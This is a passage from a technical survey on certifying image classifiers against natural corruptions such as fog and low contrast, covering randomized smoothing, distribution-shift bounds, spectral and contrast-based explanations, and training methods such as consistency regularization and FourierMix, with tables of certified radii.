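To certify a classifier, Wong and Kolter applied randomized smoothing to the code $z$. They chose three radii that contain 25%, 50% and 75% of the codes for corruptions in their validation set. With the largest noise, the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 39.4% at the middle radius, 3.9. At the largest radius, 10.2, certified accuracy was zero for every classifier. They suggest that the random codes needed for smoothing had such large norms that they came near the edge of what the generator had learned.

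Different corruptions have codes of different lengths, so the radius determines which ones a certificate covers. A radius of 3.9 covers most defocus blur and JPEG compression, but even a radius of 5 leaves out fog, snow and frost, three of the five low-frequency corruptions. Ordinary certificates degrade most on low-frequency corruptions.

Wu and colleagues use the same kind of generator but seek a deterministic proof. They join the generator to the classifier and treat the two as one network with the code as its input. They then try to prove that every code up to a length $\delta$ leads to the right label, which resembles the usual problem of certifying a classifier against small changes to pixels.

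The generator's last layer is hard to verify because it uses the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 generator has 3,072 sigmoids. A verifier typically replaces each curve with the area between two straight lines, which is easier to reason about but includes points the real network never reaches, so the verifier may report a failure that cannot happen. Wu and colleagues check each reported failure against the true curves. If the failure is false, they add a bent line that passes through the curve and cuts off the false point, then run the verifier again. The loop ends with a proof, a genuine failure or a timeout. The improvement was modest. In one CIFAR-10 fog test, the average length they could certify rose from 0.273 to 0.287.

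They then took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images for each corruption and counted how many they could verify.

| Corruption | $\delta=0.1$ | $\delta=0.2$ | $\delta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Fog is again the hard case, although part of the difference may come from the generators. Wu and colleagues point out that the meaning of $\delta$ depends on the model and the image, so fog and blur of length 0.5 may not be equally severe.

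A length of 0.5 is also small. The autoencoder models codes as draws from a bell curve, and the length is measured in standard deviations of that curve. If a single number described the fog, a range of ±0.5 would contain about 38% of the draws, and with more numbers the share would be smaller. The guarantee for the 11 verified images therefore covers only a minority of the fog that the generator is likely to produce.

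Wu and colleagues concede that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. They reply that a failed proof is useful because it comes with a counter-example. A person can look at the image, judge whether the classifier made a mistake or the generator drew something absurd, and then collect more training data where the generator is weak. This works well when the generator's set of images is too large, but not when it is too small, because a successful proof produces no image to inspect. If a generator ignored its code and always returned the clean image, verification would be easy but the result would be worthless. The only protection is to measure the approximation error on real corrupted images kept out of training.

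### Bounding accuracy over a shifted distribution

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) bounds how much accuracy a model can lose when the whole distribution of images shifts by a limited amount, rather than certifying single images. It measures the shift by the Wasserstein distance, $\epsilon$, which is the smallest average distance possible when each original image is paired with a shifted one that has the same label. Some images may move a long way if others move less, which suits weather better than one fixed limit for every image.

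Their model adds Gaussian noise to each image once and classifies the result, with no vote. For any base classifier, they prove that

$$\big|\text{accuracy on } \mathcal{D} - \text{accuracy on } \tilde{\mathcal{D}}\big| \;\le\; \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the original distribution, $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$ the shifted one, and erf the error function, a standard curve that rises from 0 to 1.

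When an image and its shifted partner are a distance $d$ apart, their noise distributions overlap. The chance of a correct answer can differ between them only by the part that does not overlap, which is $\operatorname{erf}(d/2\sqrt{2}\sigma)$. This curve flattens as $d$ grows, so spreading a given total movement unevenly across images cannot do more damage than spreading it evenly. Putting the average distance into the formula therefore gives a bound that holds however the movement is spread.

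At $\sigma=0.25$ the bound gives the following losses.

| Average $\ell_2$ shift | Largest possible loss of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 38 |
| 0.50 | 68 |
| 1.00 | 95 |
| 5.50 | 100 |

A model with 75% accuracy would still have at least 37% accuracy after an average shift of 0.25. After a shift of 5.5, the size of a modest brightening on CIFAR-10, the bound guarantees nothing. When the shift is measured in pixels, this certificate therefore has the same weakness as the ordinary one.

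Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem as TSS does, by measuring the shift in terms of the transformation. For colour shifts, they multiply the red, green and blue intensities by powers of two and measure the exponents. Doubling the red is then a shift of length 1, however many pixels the image has. With noise of $\sigma=1$ in the exponents, this shift lowers accuracy by at most 38 percentage points.

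The guarantee is even stronger for changes of hue. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, so if the defender rotates it by a completely random angle, an image whose hue has already changed produces the same mixture of random copies as the original, and accuracy cannot depend on the shift. Another version keeps only one randomly chosen colour channel and guarantees 87.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under colour shifts of any size, presumably because a single channel, rescaled to a fixed maximum, looks the same however strongly the shift has scaled it. Both guarantees hold for shifts of any size because the defender discards the information that the corruption changes. That is possible when the label does not depend on that information, as with colour on CIFAR-10, but there is no obvious comparable way to discard fog.

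The method is fast. Kumar and colleagues certified a whole distribution from 100,000 samples in about 25 seconds, and each prediction after deployment needs only one noisy copy of the input.

### A bound for any model

The bound from Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, requires no noise and no change to the model. It uses the Hellinger distance, which compares how likely two distributions make each possible input:

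$$H(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\int\big(\sqrt{p(z)}-\sqrt{q(z)}\big)^2\,dz}.$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. For a loss $\ell$ between 0 and $M$, with mean $\mathbb{E}_P$ and variance $\mathbb{V}_P$ on the original distribution $P$, Weber and colleagues prove that every $Q$ within a distance $\rho$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le \mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+2C_\rho\sqrt{\mathbb{V}_P[\ell]}+\rho^2(2-\rho^2)\left[M-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]-\frac{\mathbb{V}_P[\ell]}{M-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]}\right],$$

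where $C_\rho=(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)}$. The result holds for $\rho$ up to a limit that depends on the mean and variance.

For the plain error rate $e$, the formula simplifies if we define two angles by $\sin^2 a=e$ and $\cos b=1-\rho^2$. The worst possible error rate is $\sin^2(a+b)$ until the angles add up to 90 degrees, where the bound reaches 100%. A model with 25% error can have at most 38% error at $\rho=0.1$, 66% at $\rho=0.3$ and 90% at $\rho=0.5$. There is no guarantee for this model beyond about $\rho=0.71$.

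This bound requires only the model's losses on a sample, so it scales to ImageNet and large networks. Most earlier bounds of this type required a smooth model, and the largest dataset Weber and colleagues list for those earlier bounds is MNIST.

The Hellinger distance is poorly suited to shifts such as fog. Almost no foggy photograph would appear in a collection of clear ones, so the distance is close to 1 even when the fog is thin. Kumar and colleagues make this objection to such measures in general and prefer the Wasserstein distance because it also reflects how far apart the images are. But they go too far when they say that out-of-distribution data by definition do not overlap with the original data. If a wildlife camera starts to photograph more foxes and fewer deer, the same pictures occur in different proportions, and the Hellinger bound suits that case well.

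The bound can be loose when conditions are mixed. Suppose 10% of the images in use are foggy and the rest are clear. If the model misclassifies 25% of the clear images and every foggy one, its total error is 32.5%. The Hellinger distance for this mixture is about 0.23, and the theorem's bound at that distance is 56%, because it also covers every other shift of that size, including one that makes hard clear images more common. An operator who knows the share of foggy images should instead add the errors from the clear and foggy images directly.

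A further problem is that nobody can calculate $\rho$ directly from two collections of photographs. Two sets from the same camera on the same day would have no picture in common, so their distance would be 1 if they were treated as plain lists of images. Weber and colleagues meet a version of this problem in their proof, so they estimate the mean and variance of the loss, with a margin for sampling error, rather than use the sample as a stand-in for the true distribution. This makes the bound sound for a given $\rho$, but the user still has to choose $\rho$.

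### Rejecting unfamiliar images

A system could detect unfamiliar inputs and decline to classify them, instead of certifying predictions under a shift. DISTRO, the method in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), adds proofs to this approach. Its diffusion model cleans the image before classification, a standard detector scores how unfamiliar the image is, and a second network, which separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, is certified against attacks on unfamiliar images. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes the same cleaning step in recent smoothing systems, which match the stage of the diffusion process to the amount of added noise.

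DISTRO guarantees low confidence far from the training data, where standard detectors tend to become overconfident. Its confidence there falls towards $1/K$ for $K$ classes, the same as a uniform guess.

This is the right behaviour for an image that belongs to none of the classes, but a lorry in fog is still a lorry and should be classified as one. A detector that rejects the image has correctly detected the fog but leaves the operator without an answer, perhaps for as long as the fog lasts. Rejection makes sense if a person or another sensor can take over. The guarantee about confidence also holds only in the limit, for inputs far enough from the training data, and a moderately foggy street may not be that far away.

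### The shift must be described in advance

The main objection to this approach is that someone has to name or model the corruption before it occurs. Sun and colleagues were concerned with corruptions that a developer cannot foresee. A certificate for brightness does not cover frost, and a generator trained on fog in one camera's images may not capture fog in another's.

Li, Rimanic and colleagues answer with evidence that the benefit extends beyond the named changes. They trained a model to withstand blur, brightness, contrast and translation together, and tested it on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The table compares the model's ordinary accuracy, in per cent, with that of an undefended network and of AugMix, which led both benchmarks at the time.

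| Dataset | Undefended | AugMix | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 53.9 | 65.6 | 67.4 |
| ImageNet-C | 18.3 | 25.7 | 21.9 |

The model improved on corruptions that had not been specified in advance, such as snow and frost. But these accuracies are not certified, and both benchmarks include blur, brightness and contrast, which the model had trained for. On ImageNet-C, AugMix gained about twice as much with no certificate. Certified accuracy also declines gradually at the edge of the specified range, and it barely fell when Li, Rimanic and colleagues widened the brightness range from 40% to 50%.

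Wong and Kolter would reply that a developer needs examples of the corruption but no theory of it. They also learned a perturbation set from real photographs of about a thousand scenes under 25 kinds of lighting. On corruptions left out of training, their smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers were 65% to 84% accurate, compared with 68% for an ordinary network. The classifier with the most noise had the best certificates but was only 65% accurate. Paired clean and corrupted images are easy to make by simulation but much harder to collect for a street in fog, because the traffic has moved on by the time the air clears.

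The distributional bounds come closest to avoiding the objection, because they hold for any shift within the stated distance, including kinds nobody anticipated. However, the developer has to know the distance in advance instead of the type of shift, and choose a measure under which the expected shift is small. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their distance functions are fixed beforehand and may not suit more complex changes, and they leave weather patterns to future work.

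An ordinary $\ell_2$ certificate also requires the perturbation to be specified in advance, so the objection applies to all certification to some degree. It is weakest when the physics is simple and the range is known, as with exposure, defocus or a tilted camera. A developer who expects such changes can get a far more relevant guarantee from TSS than from an $\ell_2$ certificate, often with little loss of accuracy. Fog has no such certificate yet, because the learned sets cover only its milder forms, on small images, and the distributional bounds have no distance measure under which fog is a small shift.

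## Why fog and low contrast cost the most

Fog and reduced contrast cause three quarters of what the Gaussian-trained classifier loses on the low-frequency corruptions of CIFAR-10. Much of this loss may occur simply because they make the picture fainter while the smoothing noise stays as strong as before. The usual explanation, which Sun and colleagues adopt, is that training on Gaussian noise protects a network against fine-grained changes but not against changes that vary slowly across the image. That explanation has good experimental support, but it does not easily account for brightness, which is also a low-frequency corruption and causes almost no loss.

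### The spectral explanation

The power in a natural photograph falls roughly with the square of the frequency, while Gaussian noise has the same power at every frequency. If the two have equal power at frequency 4, on the CIFAR scale of 0 to 16, then the photograph has about 16 times the power of the noise at frequency 1 and about one sixteenth of it at frequency 16.

A linear filter shows what a network could learn from such images. To recover a picture from noise with the smallest average squared error, the best linear filter multiplies each frequency by

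$$\frac{S}{S+N},$$

where $S$ is the power of the picture at that frequency and $N$ the power of the noise. In the example the multiplier is 0.94 at frequency 1 and 0.06 at frequency 16. If a corruption adds a pattern of $\ell_2$ size 4, about 3.8 of it gets through at frequency 1 and only 0.24 at frequency 16.

As with a linear filter, training a neural network on noise encourages it to discard fine detail and rely on coarse structure, although the network itself is not linear. It then handles pixel noise well but is badly affected by corruptions that disturb the coarse structure.

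### Evidence from networks without certificates

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) reported the trade-off in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, before anyone had looked for it in certified radii. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation up to 0.1, then tested it on corrupted images without smoothing. Its average accuracy on the corruptions was 81%, compared with 76% for an ordinary network, but it was less accurate on fog (72% against 90%) and low contrast (59% against 92%). With training noise of up to 0.4, accuracy on low contrast fell to 42%. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on both corruptions, though less on contrast.

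Ford and colleagues' ImageNet results depend on whether the corrupted images were saved as JPEGs. When they applied the heaviest fog in memory, the ordinary network was 51% accurate and the noise-trained one 40%. On the published benchmark, which consists of JPEG files, the figures were 43% and 40%. Compression artefacts hurt the ordinary network more, which hid most of the disadvantage of noise training.

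Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) proposed the spectral explanation for this trade-off in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. In one of several tests, they trained networks with a filter on their input. A filter that removed high frequencies raised accuracy on shot noise from 68% to 74% but lowered it on fog from 90% to 82% and on contrast from 82% to 69%. Filtering thus produced the same trade-off as noise training, even though no noise was added. A filter that removed low frequencies lowered accuracy everywhere, by 14 points on shot noise but only 2 on fog.

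They also added noise restricted to a band of frequencies, always with an $\ell_2$ norm of 8. When the noise was in a narrow band at the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained network. At high frequencies, both of those networks did far better than the ordinary one.

Their best-known tool is the Fourier heat map. They scaled a single striped pattern to an $\ell_2$ size of 4, added it to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and recorded the error rate. They repeated this for every possible pattern and mapped the results, with the lowest frequencies at the centre and the highest at the edges. The ordinary network was sensitive to everything except a small area at the centre. Noise training made the network much less sensitive to patterns in the outer parts of the map, but it also shrank the area at the centre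 where the network was not sensitive.

One experiment by Yin and colleagues went against the explanation. They measured how strong the fog corruption is at each frequency and trained a network on random noise with the same strengths. This should have helped if only the frequency content of fog mattered, but accuracy fell from 96% to 91% in the lightest fog and from 74% to 46% in the heaviest, even though the heat map showed that the network had become more robust to low-frequency patterns. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies because photographs have little there, but cannot so easily ignore the low frequencies that hold most of the picture. That seems right, so knowing which frequencies a corruption affects is not enough to predict the harm.

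Heat maps also differ between networks. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture.

### Heat maps of certified radii

Sun and colleagues repeated the heat-map test using certified radii instead of error rates. They added a single-frequency pattern of size 4 to each of 200 images, computed the certified radius around each result, and plotted the ACR. They treated the three colour channels separately. If the size of 4 applies to each channel, the pattern changes a typical pixel value by about 0.125, or 32 brightness levels, which is easy to see but does not hide the object.

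The average certified radius (ACR) of models trained with Gaussian augmentation, SmoothAdv or MACER stayed below 0.3 throughout the low-to-mid range, compared with 0.46 to 0.54 on clean images. It was high near the edges of the map.

The certified heat maps alone do not show that noise training causes the weakness. Yin and colleagues could compare their noise-trained network with an ordinary one, but the certified maps have no such control because smoothing gives an ordinary network hardly any certified radius.

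### Results for single corruptions

The group averages combine corruptions with very different ACRs. The next table gives the ACR that Sun and colleagues measured for the Gaussian-trained baseline on each of the fifteen standard corruptions.

| Group | Corruption | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None (clean images) | 0.461 | 0.238 | 0.600 |
| Low | Brightness | 0.439 | 0.207 | 0.419 |
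| Low | Snow | 0.394 | 0.177 | 0.148 |
| Low | Frost | 0.347 | 0.153 | 0.170 |
| Low | Fog | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.013 |
| Low | Contrast | 0.137 | 0.051 | 0.027 |
| Mid | Defocus blur | 0.380 | 0.181 | 0.174 |
| Mid | Frosted-glass blur | 0.346 | 0.170 | 0.227 |
| Mid | Motion blur | 0.338 | 0.157 | 0.212 |
| Mid | Zoom blur | 0.357 | 0.169 | 0.201 |
| Mid | Elastic distortion | 0.342 | 0.159 | 0.325 |
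| High | Gaussian noise | 0.448 | 0.214 | 0.342 |
| High | Shot noise | 0.448 | 0.218 | 0.324 |
| High | Impulse noise | 0.421 | 0.193 | 0.310 |
| High | Pixelation | 0.420 | 0.206 | 0.440 |
| High | JPEG compression | 0.440 | 0.209 | 0.507 |

On CIFAR-10, contrast reduces the classifier's ACR by 70% from its clean value and fog reduces it by 59%, compared with 25% for frost, 15% for snow and 5% for brightness. Without fog and contrast, the low-frequency group averages an ACR of 0.393, above the mid-frequency group's 0.353. Excluding them also reverses the order of the two groups on CIFAR-100 (0.179 against 0.167) and ImageNet (0.246 against 0.228).

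The reversal is better supported on some datasets than on others. On ImageNet it depends on brightness alone, since snow and frost both score below every mid-frequency corruption. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) reports a smaller independent repeat on CIFAR-10. There, the low-frequency group without fog and contrast averages 0.341 and the mid-frequency group 0.349, which is no real difference. It seems safe to say that on small images, low-frequency corruptions other than fog and contrast lower scores about as much as blur does.

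Brightness is the hardest case for the spectral explanation. A uniform shift in brightness has the lowest possible frequency, so a simple version of the explanation implies that it should be the worst corruption. A defender could point to the heat maps of Yin and colleagues, where the safe area at the centre shrank under noise training but did not disappear. The vulnerable range would then begin just above the lowest frequencies. This fits the data but makes the explanation harder to refute.

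The C-bar sets give cleaner evidence in its favour. The table covers the five corruptions that the CIFAR and ImageNet versions share.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue noise | 0.351 | 0.151 | 0.394 |
| Brown noise | 0.255 | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Checkerboard | 0.310 | 0.114 | 0.250 |
| Sparkles | 0.251 | 0.097 | 0.400 |
| Inverse sparkles | 0.222 | 0.097 | 0.152 |

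Blue noise and brown noise are random patterns added to the image, with blue noise concentrated at high frequencies and brown noise at low ones. Brown noise causes a far larger loss on every dataset, including 45% on CIFAR-10 against 24% for blue noise. The worst result on the ImageNet set is 0.065, for a cloud-like pattern called plasma noise.

### A fainter picture under the same noise

A different explanation starts from the smoothing formula. A limited search found no published version of it, so the derivation below has had less scrutiny than the spectral explanation.

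Reducing the contrast of an image $x$ by a factor $c$ around a grey level $m$ gives $x_c = m + c(x-m)$. Smoothing then adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, which we can write as $\sigma\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I)$:

$$x_c + \sigma\varepsilon \;=\; m + c\left[(x-m) + \frac{\sigma}{c}\,\varepsilon\right].$$

The right-hand side is a faint copy of the original image with noise of $\sigma/c$. If the base classifier ignores contrast, it gives that copy the same label as the full-contrast version. The winning share $p_A$ at $x_c$ under noise $\sigma$ is therefore the share at $x$ under noise $\sigma/c$, and the certified radius is

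$$R_\sigma(x_c) \;=\; \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A) \;=\; c\cdot\frac{\sigma}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A) \;=\; c\cdot R_{\sigma/c}(x).$$

Low contrast therefore makes the noise act as if it were stronger, which reduces the number of correct votes, and it also multiplies the remaining radius by $c$. At $c = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise acts as if $\sigma$ were 1.25, and the radius is one fifth of what the clean image would get at $\sigma = 1.25$.

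Fading all images towards the same grey multiplies the distances between them by $c$, so two images that were 10 apart are only 2 apart at $c = 0.2$. If they have different labels, no classifier can label both correctly and be robust to changes of more than 1 on both. Part of the loss under low contrast therefore comes from the images rather than from smoothing, and it would affect any defence measured in $\ell_2$ distance, including CROWN-IBP.

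Jeong and colleagues trained and certified a Gaussian baseline on CIFAR-10 at three noise levels, and the clean results give a rough idea of the size of the effect.

| Contrast factor $c$ | Noise acts like | Clean accuracy at that noise | Clean ACR at that noise | Predicted ACR at low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 76.6% | 0.424 | 0.424 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 65.7% | 0.525 | 0.263 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 47.1% | 0.511 | 0.128 |

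Halving the contrast should reduce the ACR by 38%, and halving it again should bring the total reduction to 70%. Beyond that, the clean ACR no longer rises to offset part of the loss. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports that the clean ACR on CIFAR-10 peaks at about 0.5 and falls to 0.32 at a noise level of 3. An image faded to a twelfth of its contrast would therefore have an ACR of about 0.03.

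These predictions are optimistic, because lower contrast itself makes noise-trained networks less accurate. When Ford and colleagues tested their noise-trained network on CIFAR-10 images without added noise, its accuracy fell from 91% at the mildest contrast reduction to 19% at the most severe. The ordinary network's accuracy fell only from 95% to 86%. Presumably noise training had taught the network to treat faint variation as noise, and nearly all variation in a faded image is faint.

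A weaker form of the formula holds without the assumption. For any base classifier $f$ and a fixed grey level, define $f'$ as the classifier that first fades its input by $c$ and then applies $f$. The radius of $f$ on the faded image is exactly $c$ times the radius of $f'$ on the original at noise $\sigma/c$. The best ACR that any training method could reach at low contrast is therefore $c$ times the best clean ACR possible at noise $\sigma/c$. The highest clean ACR that Jeong and colleagues list at noise 1.0 is 0.815. With $c = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, $\sigma/c$ is 1.0, so even if $f'$ matched that figure, $f$ would reach an ACR of only 0.20 on the faded images.

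If the attacker acts before the fading, the factor $c$ drops out, as in the simple fog model. At a quarter of the contrast, a classifier that ignores contrast would then have an ACR of 0.511, higher than on clean images at $\sigma=0.25$, even though it would mislabel many more of the faded images.

### How well the contrast explanation fits

Sun and colleagues left out accuracy on corrupted images, but Jeong and colleagues report it for each level of severity. The table gives their results for the Gaussian baseline, which had an ACR of 0.424 and 77% accuracy on clean images.

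| Severity | Contrast, ACR | Contrast, accuracy | Fog, ACR | Fog, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.332 | 66% | 0.360 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.166 | 49% | 0.251 | 65% |
| 3 | 0.113 | 39% | 0.173 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.071 | 25% | 0.125 | 42% |
| 5 | 0.046 | 18% | 0.078 | 31% |

Averaged over severities, contrast comes to 0.146 and fog to 0.197, close to the 0.137 and 0.187 of Sun and colleagues.

Dividing ACR by accuracy gives the average radius of the correctly labelled images. It is 0.55 on clean images and about 0.25 at the highest severity of both fog and low contrast. In the heaviest fog, accuracy also falls by more than half. In moderate fog, at severity 2, accuracy is only 12 points below its clean value, but the average radius has already dropped by 30%.

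Fog and low contrast shrink the radius more than other corruptions do for the same loss of accuracy. The classifier is about equally accurate in the heaviest snow (57%) and the middle level of fog (56%), but the ACR is 0.277 in snow and 0.173 in fog. The contrast formula predicts such a gap because it multiplies the radius of every correctly labelled image by $c$.

The formula also predicts ACR from accuracy, without needing to know how much each severity level reduces contrast. An accuracy of about 66% should go with an ACR of about 0.26, and 47% with about 0.13. Fog at severity 2 is close, with 65% and 0.251. Contrast has 66% and 0.332 at severity 1, and 49% and 0.166 at severity 2, so its radii are about a quarter to a third larger than predicted. This is probably because the predictions use networks trained at the stronger noise, whereas the tested network was trained only at 0.25 and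 starts to make mistakes at milder fading, when the radii have shrunk less. Jeong and colleagues used only 100 images for each corruption and severity, so each accuracy figure is uncertain by up to about ten points in either direction, and the agreement is encouraging but weak evidence for the formula.

A uniform brightness shift leaves the contrast unchanged, so $c$ is 1 and the formula predicts no loss. This is close to the 5% loss that Sun and colleagues measured.

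The contrast explanation may also help explain the ImageNet results, where fog and contrast eliminated nearly all the certificates. Sun and colleagues smoothed ImageNet with twice as much noise, so when an image is reduced to one fifth of its contrast, the noise acts like 2.5 instead of 1.25. Larger images are easier to recognise through noise, though, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Loss of contrast does not explain several results, which need the spectral explanation. The heat maps show that adding a low-frequency pattern to a full-contrast image lowers the ACR, but adding a high-frequency pattern does not. Brown noise lowers the ACR much more than blue noise does, which must be for a similar reason. Fog fades the picture and also adds a slowly varying cloud, but the formula covers only the fading. The spectral explanation is less useful for pure contrast reduction, which weakens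 every frequency of the picture by the same factor and looks like a low-frequency corruption only because most of the picture's content is at low frequencies.

### An experiment that would separate them

Certifying fog's two parts separately, alongside ordinary fog at the same severities, would show how much of the loss each explanation accounts for. One set of test images would be blended with uniform grey, which reduces contrast without adding a pattern. Another would receive the cloud pattern at full contrast. With 500 images at each of five severities, certifying these two sets would take about 21 hours on the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

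A second test could fade only some frequencies. If the spectral explanation is the main one, fading the fine detail should hurt a noise-trained classifier very little, and fading the coarse structure should hurt it about as much as fading the whole image. This would not test the factor $c$, which requires a network that ignores contrast. Training on noisy images of randomly varied contrast might produce one, and we could then compare its ACR on faded images with $c$ times its clean ACR at noise $\sigma/c$.

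If the cloud pattern causes most of the loss, training on a wider range of frequencies could recover much of it. If fading causes most of it, training can help the network classify faint images, but it cannot raise the ACR above the limit set by the lower contrast.

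## Whether training or test-time repair closes the gap

Better training can raise a smoothed classifier's average certified radius (ACR) on corrupted CIFAR images to the level the Gaussian-trained baseline reaches on clean ones. On ImageNet, the same training recovers about two fifths of the ACR lost to corruption, but almost none of the loss in fog. Most of the improvement comes from adding consistency regularization to the training objective, and less comes from the image augmentations designed for this purpose. Sun and colleagues found that adapting the classifier to corrupted images at test time made the radii slightly smaller. Denoising each noisy copy of an image before classification has greatly improved certificates on standard test images, but those results do not include fog.

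### Consistency regularization

Consistency regularization penalizes a classifier for giving different predictions on different noisy copies of an image. This makes the predictions agree more often, which enlarges the certified radius. Jeong and Shin introduced it to randomized smoothing in 2020.

During training, the network processes several noisy copies of each image and produces a list of class probabilities for each copy, $p_1,\dots,p_n$. Write $\bar p$ for their average. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD),

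$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p(c)\ln\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two lists of probabilities is zero when they are equal and grows as they become more different. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.5 on another. The penalty is about 0.10. If the network gave it 0.7 on both copies, the average would be the same, but the penalty would be zero.

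The penalty is also zero if the network assigns the right class a probability of only 0.1 on both copies, so training still needs the ordinary classification loss. Consistency training did so badly on the reversed colours in the tests of GLEAN because the penalty doesn't measure whether predictions are correct.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, JSD raised the baseline's ACR from 0.461 to 0.535, about the same as MACER's 0.539. On the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, JSD's mean ACR (mACR) was 0.439, higher than MACER's 0.426.

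### AutoAugment and AugMix

Augmentation alters the training images to make them more varied. AutoAugment uses reinforcement learning to find a good policy for choosing the alterations. AugMix applies randomly chosen operations to an image and blends the results. It also uses JSD, but to compare differently altered copies of an image instead of noisy ones. Its operations come from AutoAugment's list, excluding those that overlap with the ImageNet-C corruptions.

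Both methods were meant for ordinary networks. To make them usable for smoothing, Sun and colleagues added Gaussian noise to half of the images in each training batch.

AutoAugment without JSD raised the mACR on CIFAR-10-C from 0.363 to 0.372 but lowered it on the C-bar set from 0.314 to 0.304. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the large overlap between AutoAugment's operations and the CIFAR-10-C corruptions. The method's ACR is 0.411 on clean images but 0.451 under Gaussian noise, although corruption is unlikely to increase the radii. The clean figure may come from a sample of different difficulty, so the method's relative loss is not worth calculating.

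### How FourierMix works

Sun and colleagues designed their own augmentation, FourierMix, to cover all spatial frequencies evenly. Each striped pattern in an image's Fourier transform has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. FourierMix changes both:

1. Transform the image and multiply the amplitude at every frequency by a random factor between $1-s_A$ and $1+s_A$. The severity $s_A$ ranges from 0.2 to 0.6.
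2. Add a random angle between $-s_P$ and $s_P$ to every phase. On CIFAR images the limit $s_P$ ranges from 15 to 45 degrees. On ImageNet it goes up to 135 degrees, because larger pictures remain recognisable under bigger phase changes.
3. Transform back to pixels.
4. Make an affine copy of the original, for example one that is rotated, shifted or stretched, and blend it with the result at a random ratio.
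5. Repeat these steps several times, average the pictures with random weights, and blend the average with the original.

FourierMix changes each frequency by a similar proportion of its existing amplitude, unlike Gaussian noise. The phase changes are similar in size to the amplitude changes. Shifting a pattern's phase by an angle $\theta$ alters the pattern by $2\sin(\theta/2)$ times its amplitude, which is 26% at 15 degrees and 77% at 45.

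The phase needs a limit because it carries most of the information about what an image shows. The random angles come from a bell curve cut off at $\pm s_P$, but the curve is so wide that all angles within the limit are almost equally likely.

### The hierarchical consistency loss

FourierMix comes with its own consistency penalty, hierarchical consistency regularization (HCR). For each training image, take the original and $k=2$ FourierMix versions, and make $s=2$ noisy copies of each. The network then produces six lists of probabilities. Write $p_{j,i}$ for the list from noisy copy $i$ of version $j$, $\bar p_j$ for the average over the noisy copies of version $j$, and $\bar p$ for the average of all six. The penalty is

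$$L_{\text{HCR}} = \frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{j=0}^{k}\left[\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar p_j\,\|\,\bar p)+\frac{\eta}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\mathrm{KL}(p_{j,i}\,\|\,\bar p_j)\right].$$

The term with weight $\eta$ penalizes disagreement between predictions on noisy copies of the same version, which matters for the certified radius. The term with weight $\lambda$ penalizes disagreement between predictions on different versions, which matters for robustness to corruption. The ordinary classification loss applies only to the noisy copies of the original image, so the network learns to label the augmented versions only by being trained to make consistent predictions across versions.

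The hierarchy has an effect only if the two weights differ. With $\lambda=\eta$, the disagreements within and between versions add up to a single JSD over all six lists. Sun and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 40 and $\eta$ to 10 on CIFAR-10, so disagreement between versions counted four times as much as disagreement within them. On ImageNet they set both to 5, which makes HCR an ordinary JSD over the six lists. That may be one reason it did no better there than the simpler penalty. Their explanation is that such a strict penalty increases certified radius but lowers accuracy, which leaves the ACR about the same.

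### How much each part contributes

The table gives the ACR for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.301 | 0.353 | 0.435 |
| Gaussian + JSD | 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.346 | 0.451 | 0.520 |
| AutoAugment + JSD | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.343 | 0.395 | 0.464 |
| AugMix + JSD | 0.518 | 0.430 | 0.357 | 0.436 | 0.496 |
| AugMix + HCR | 0.520 | 0.437 | 0.369 | 0.444 | 0.497 |
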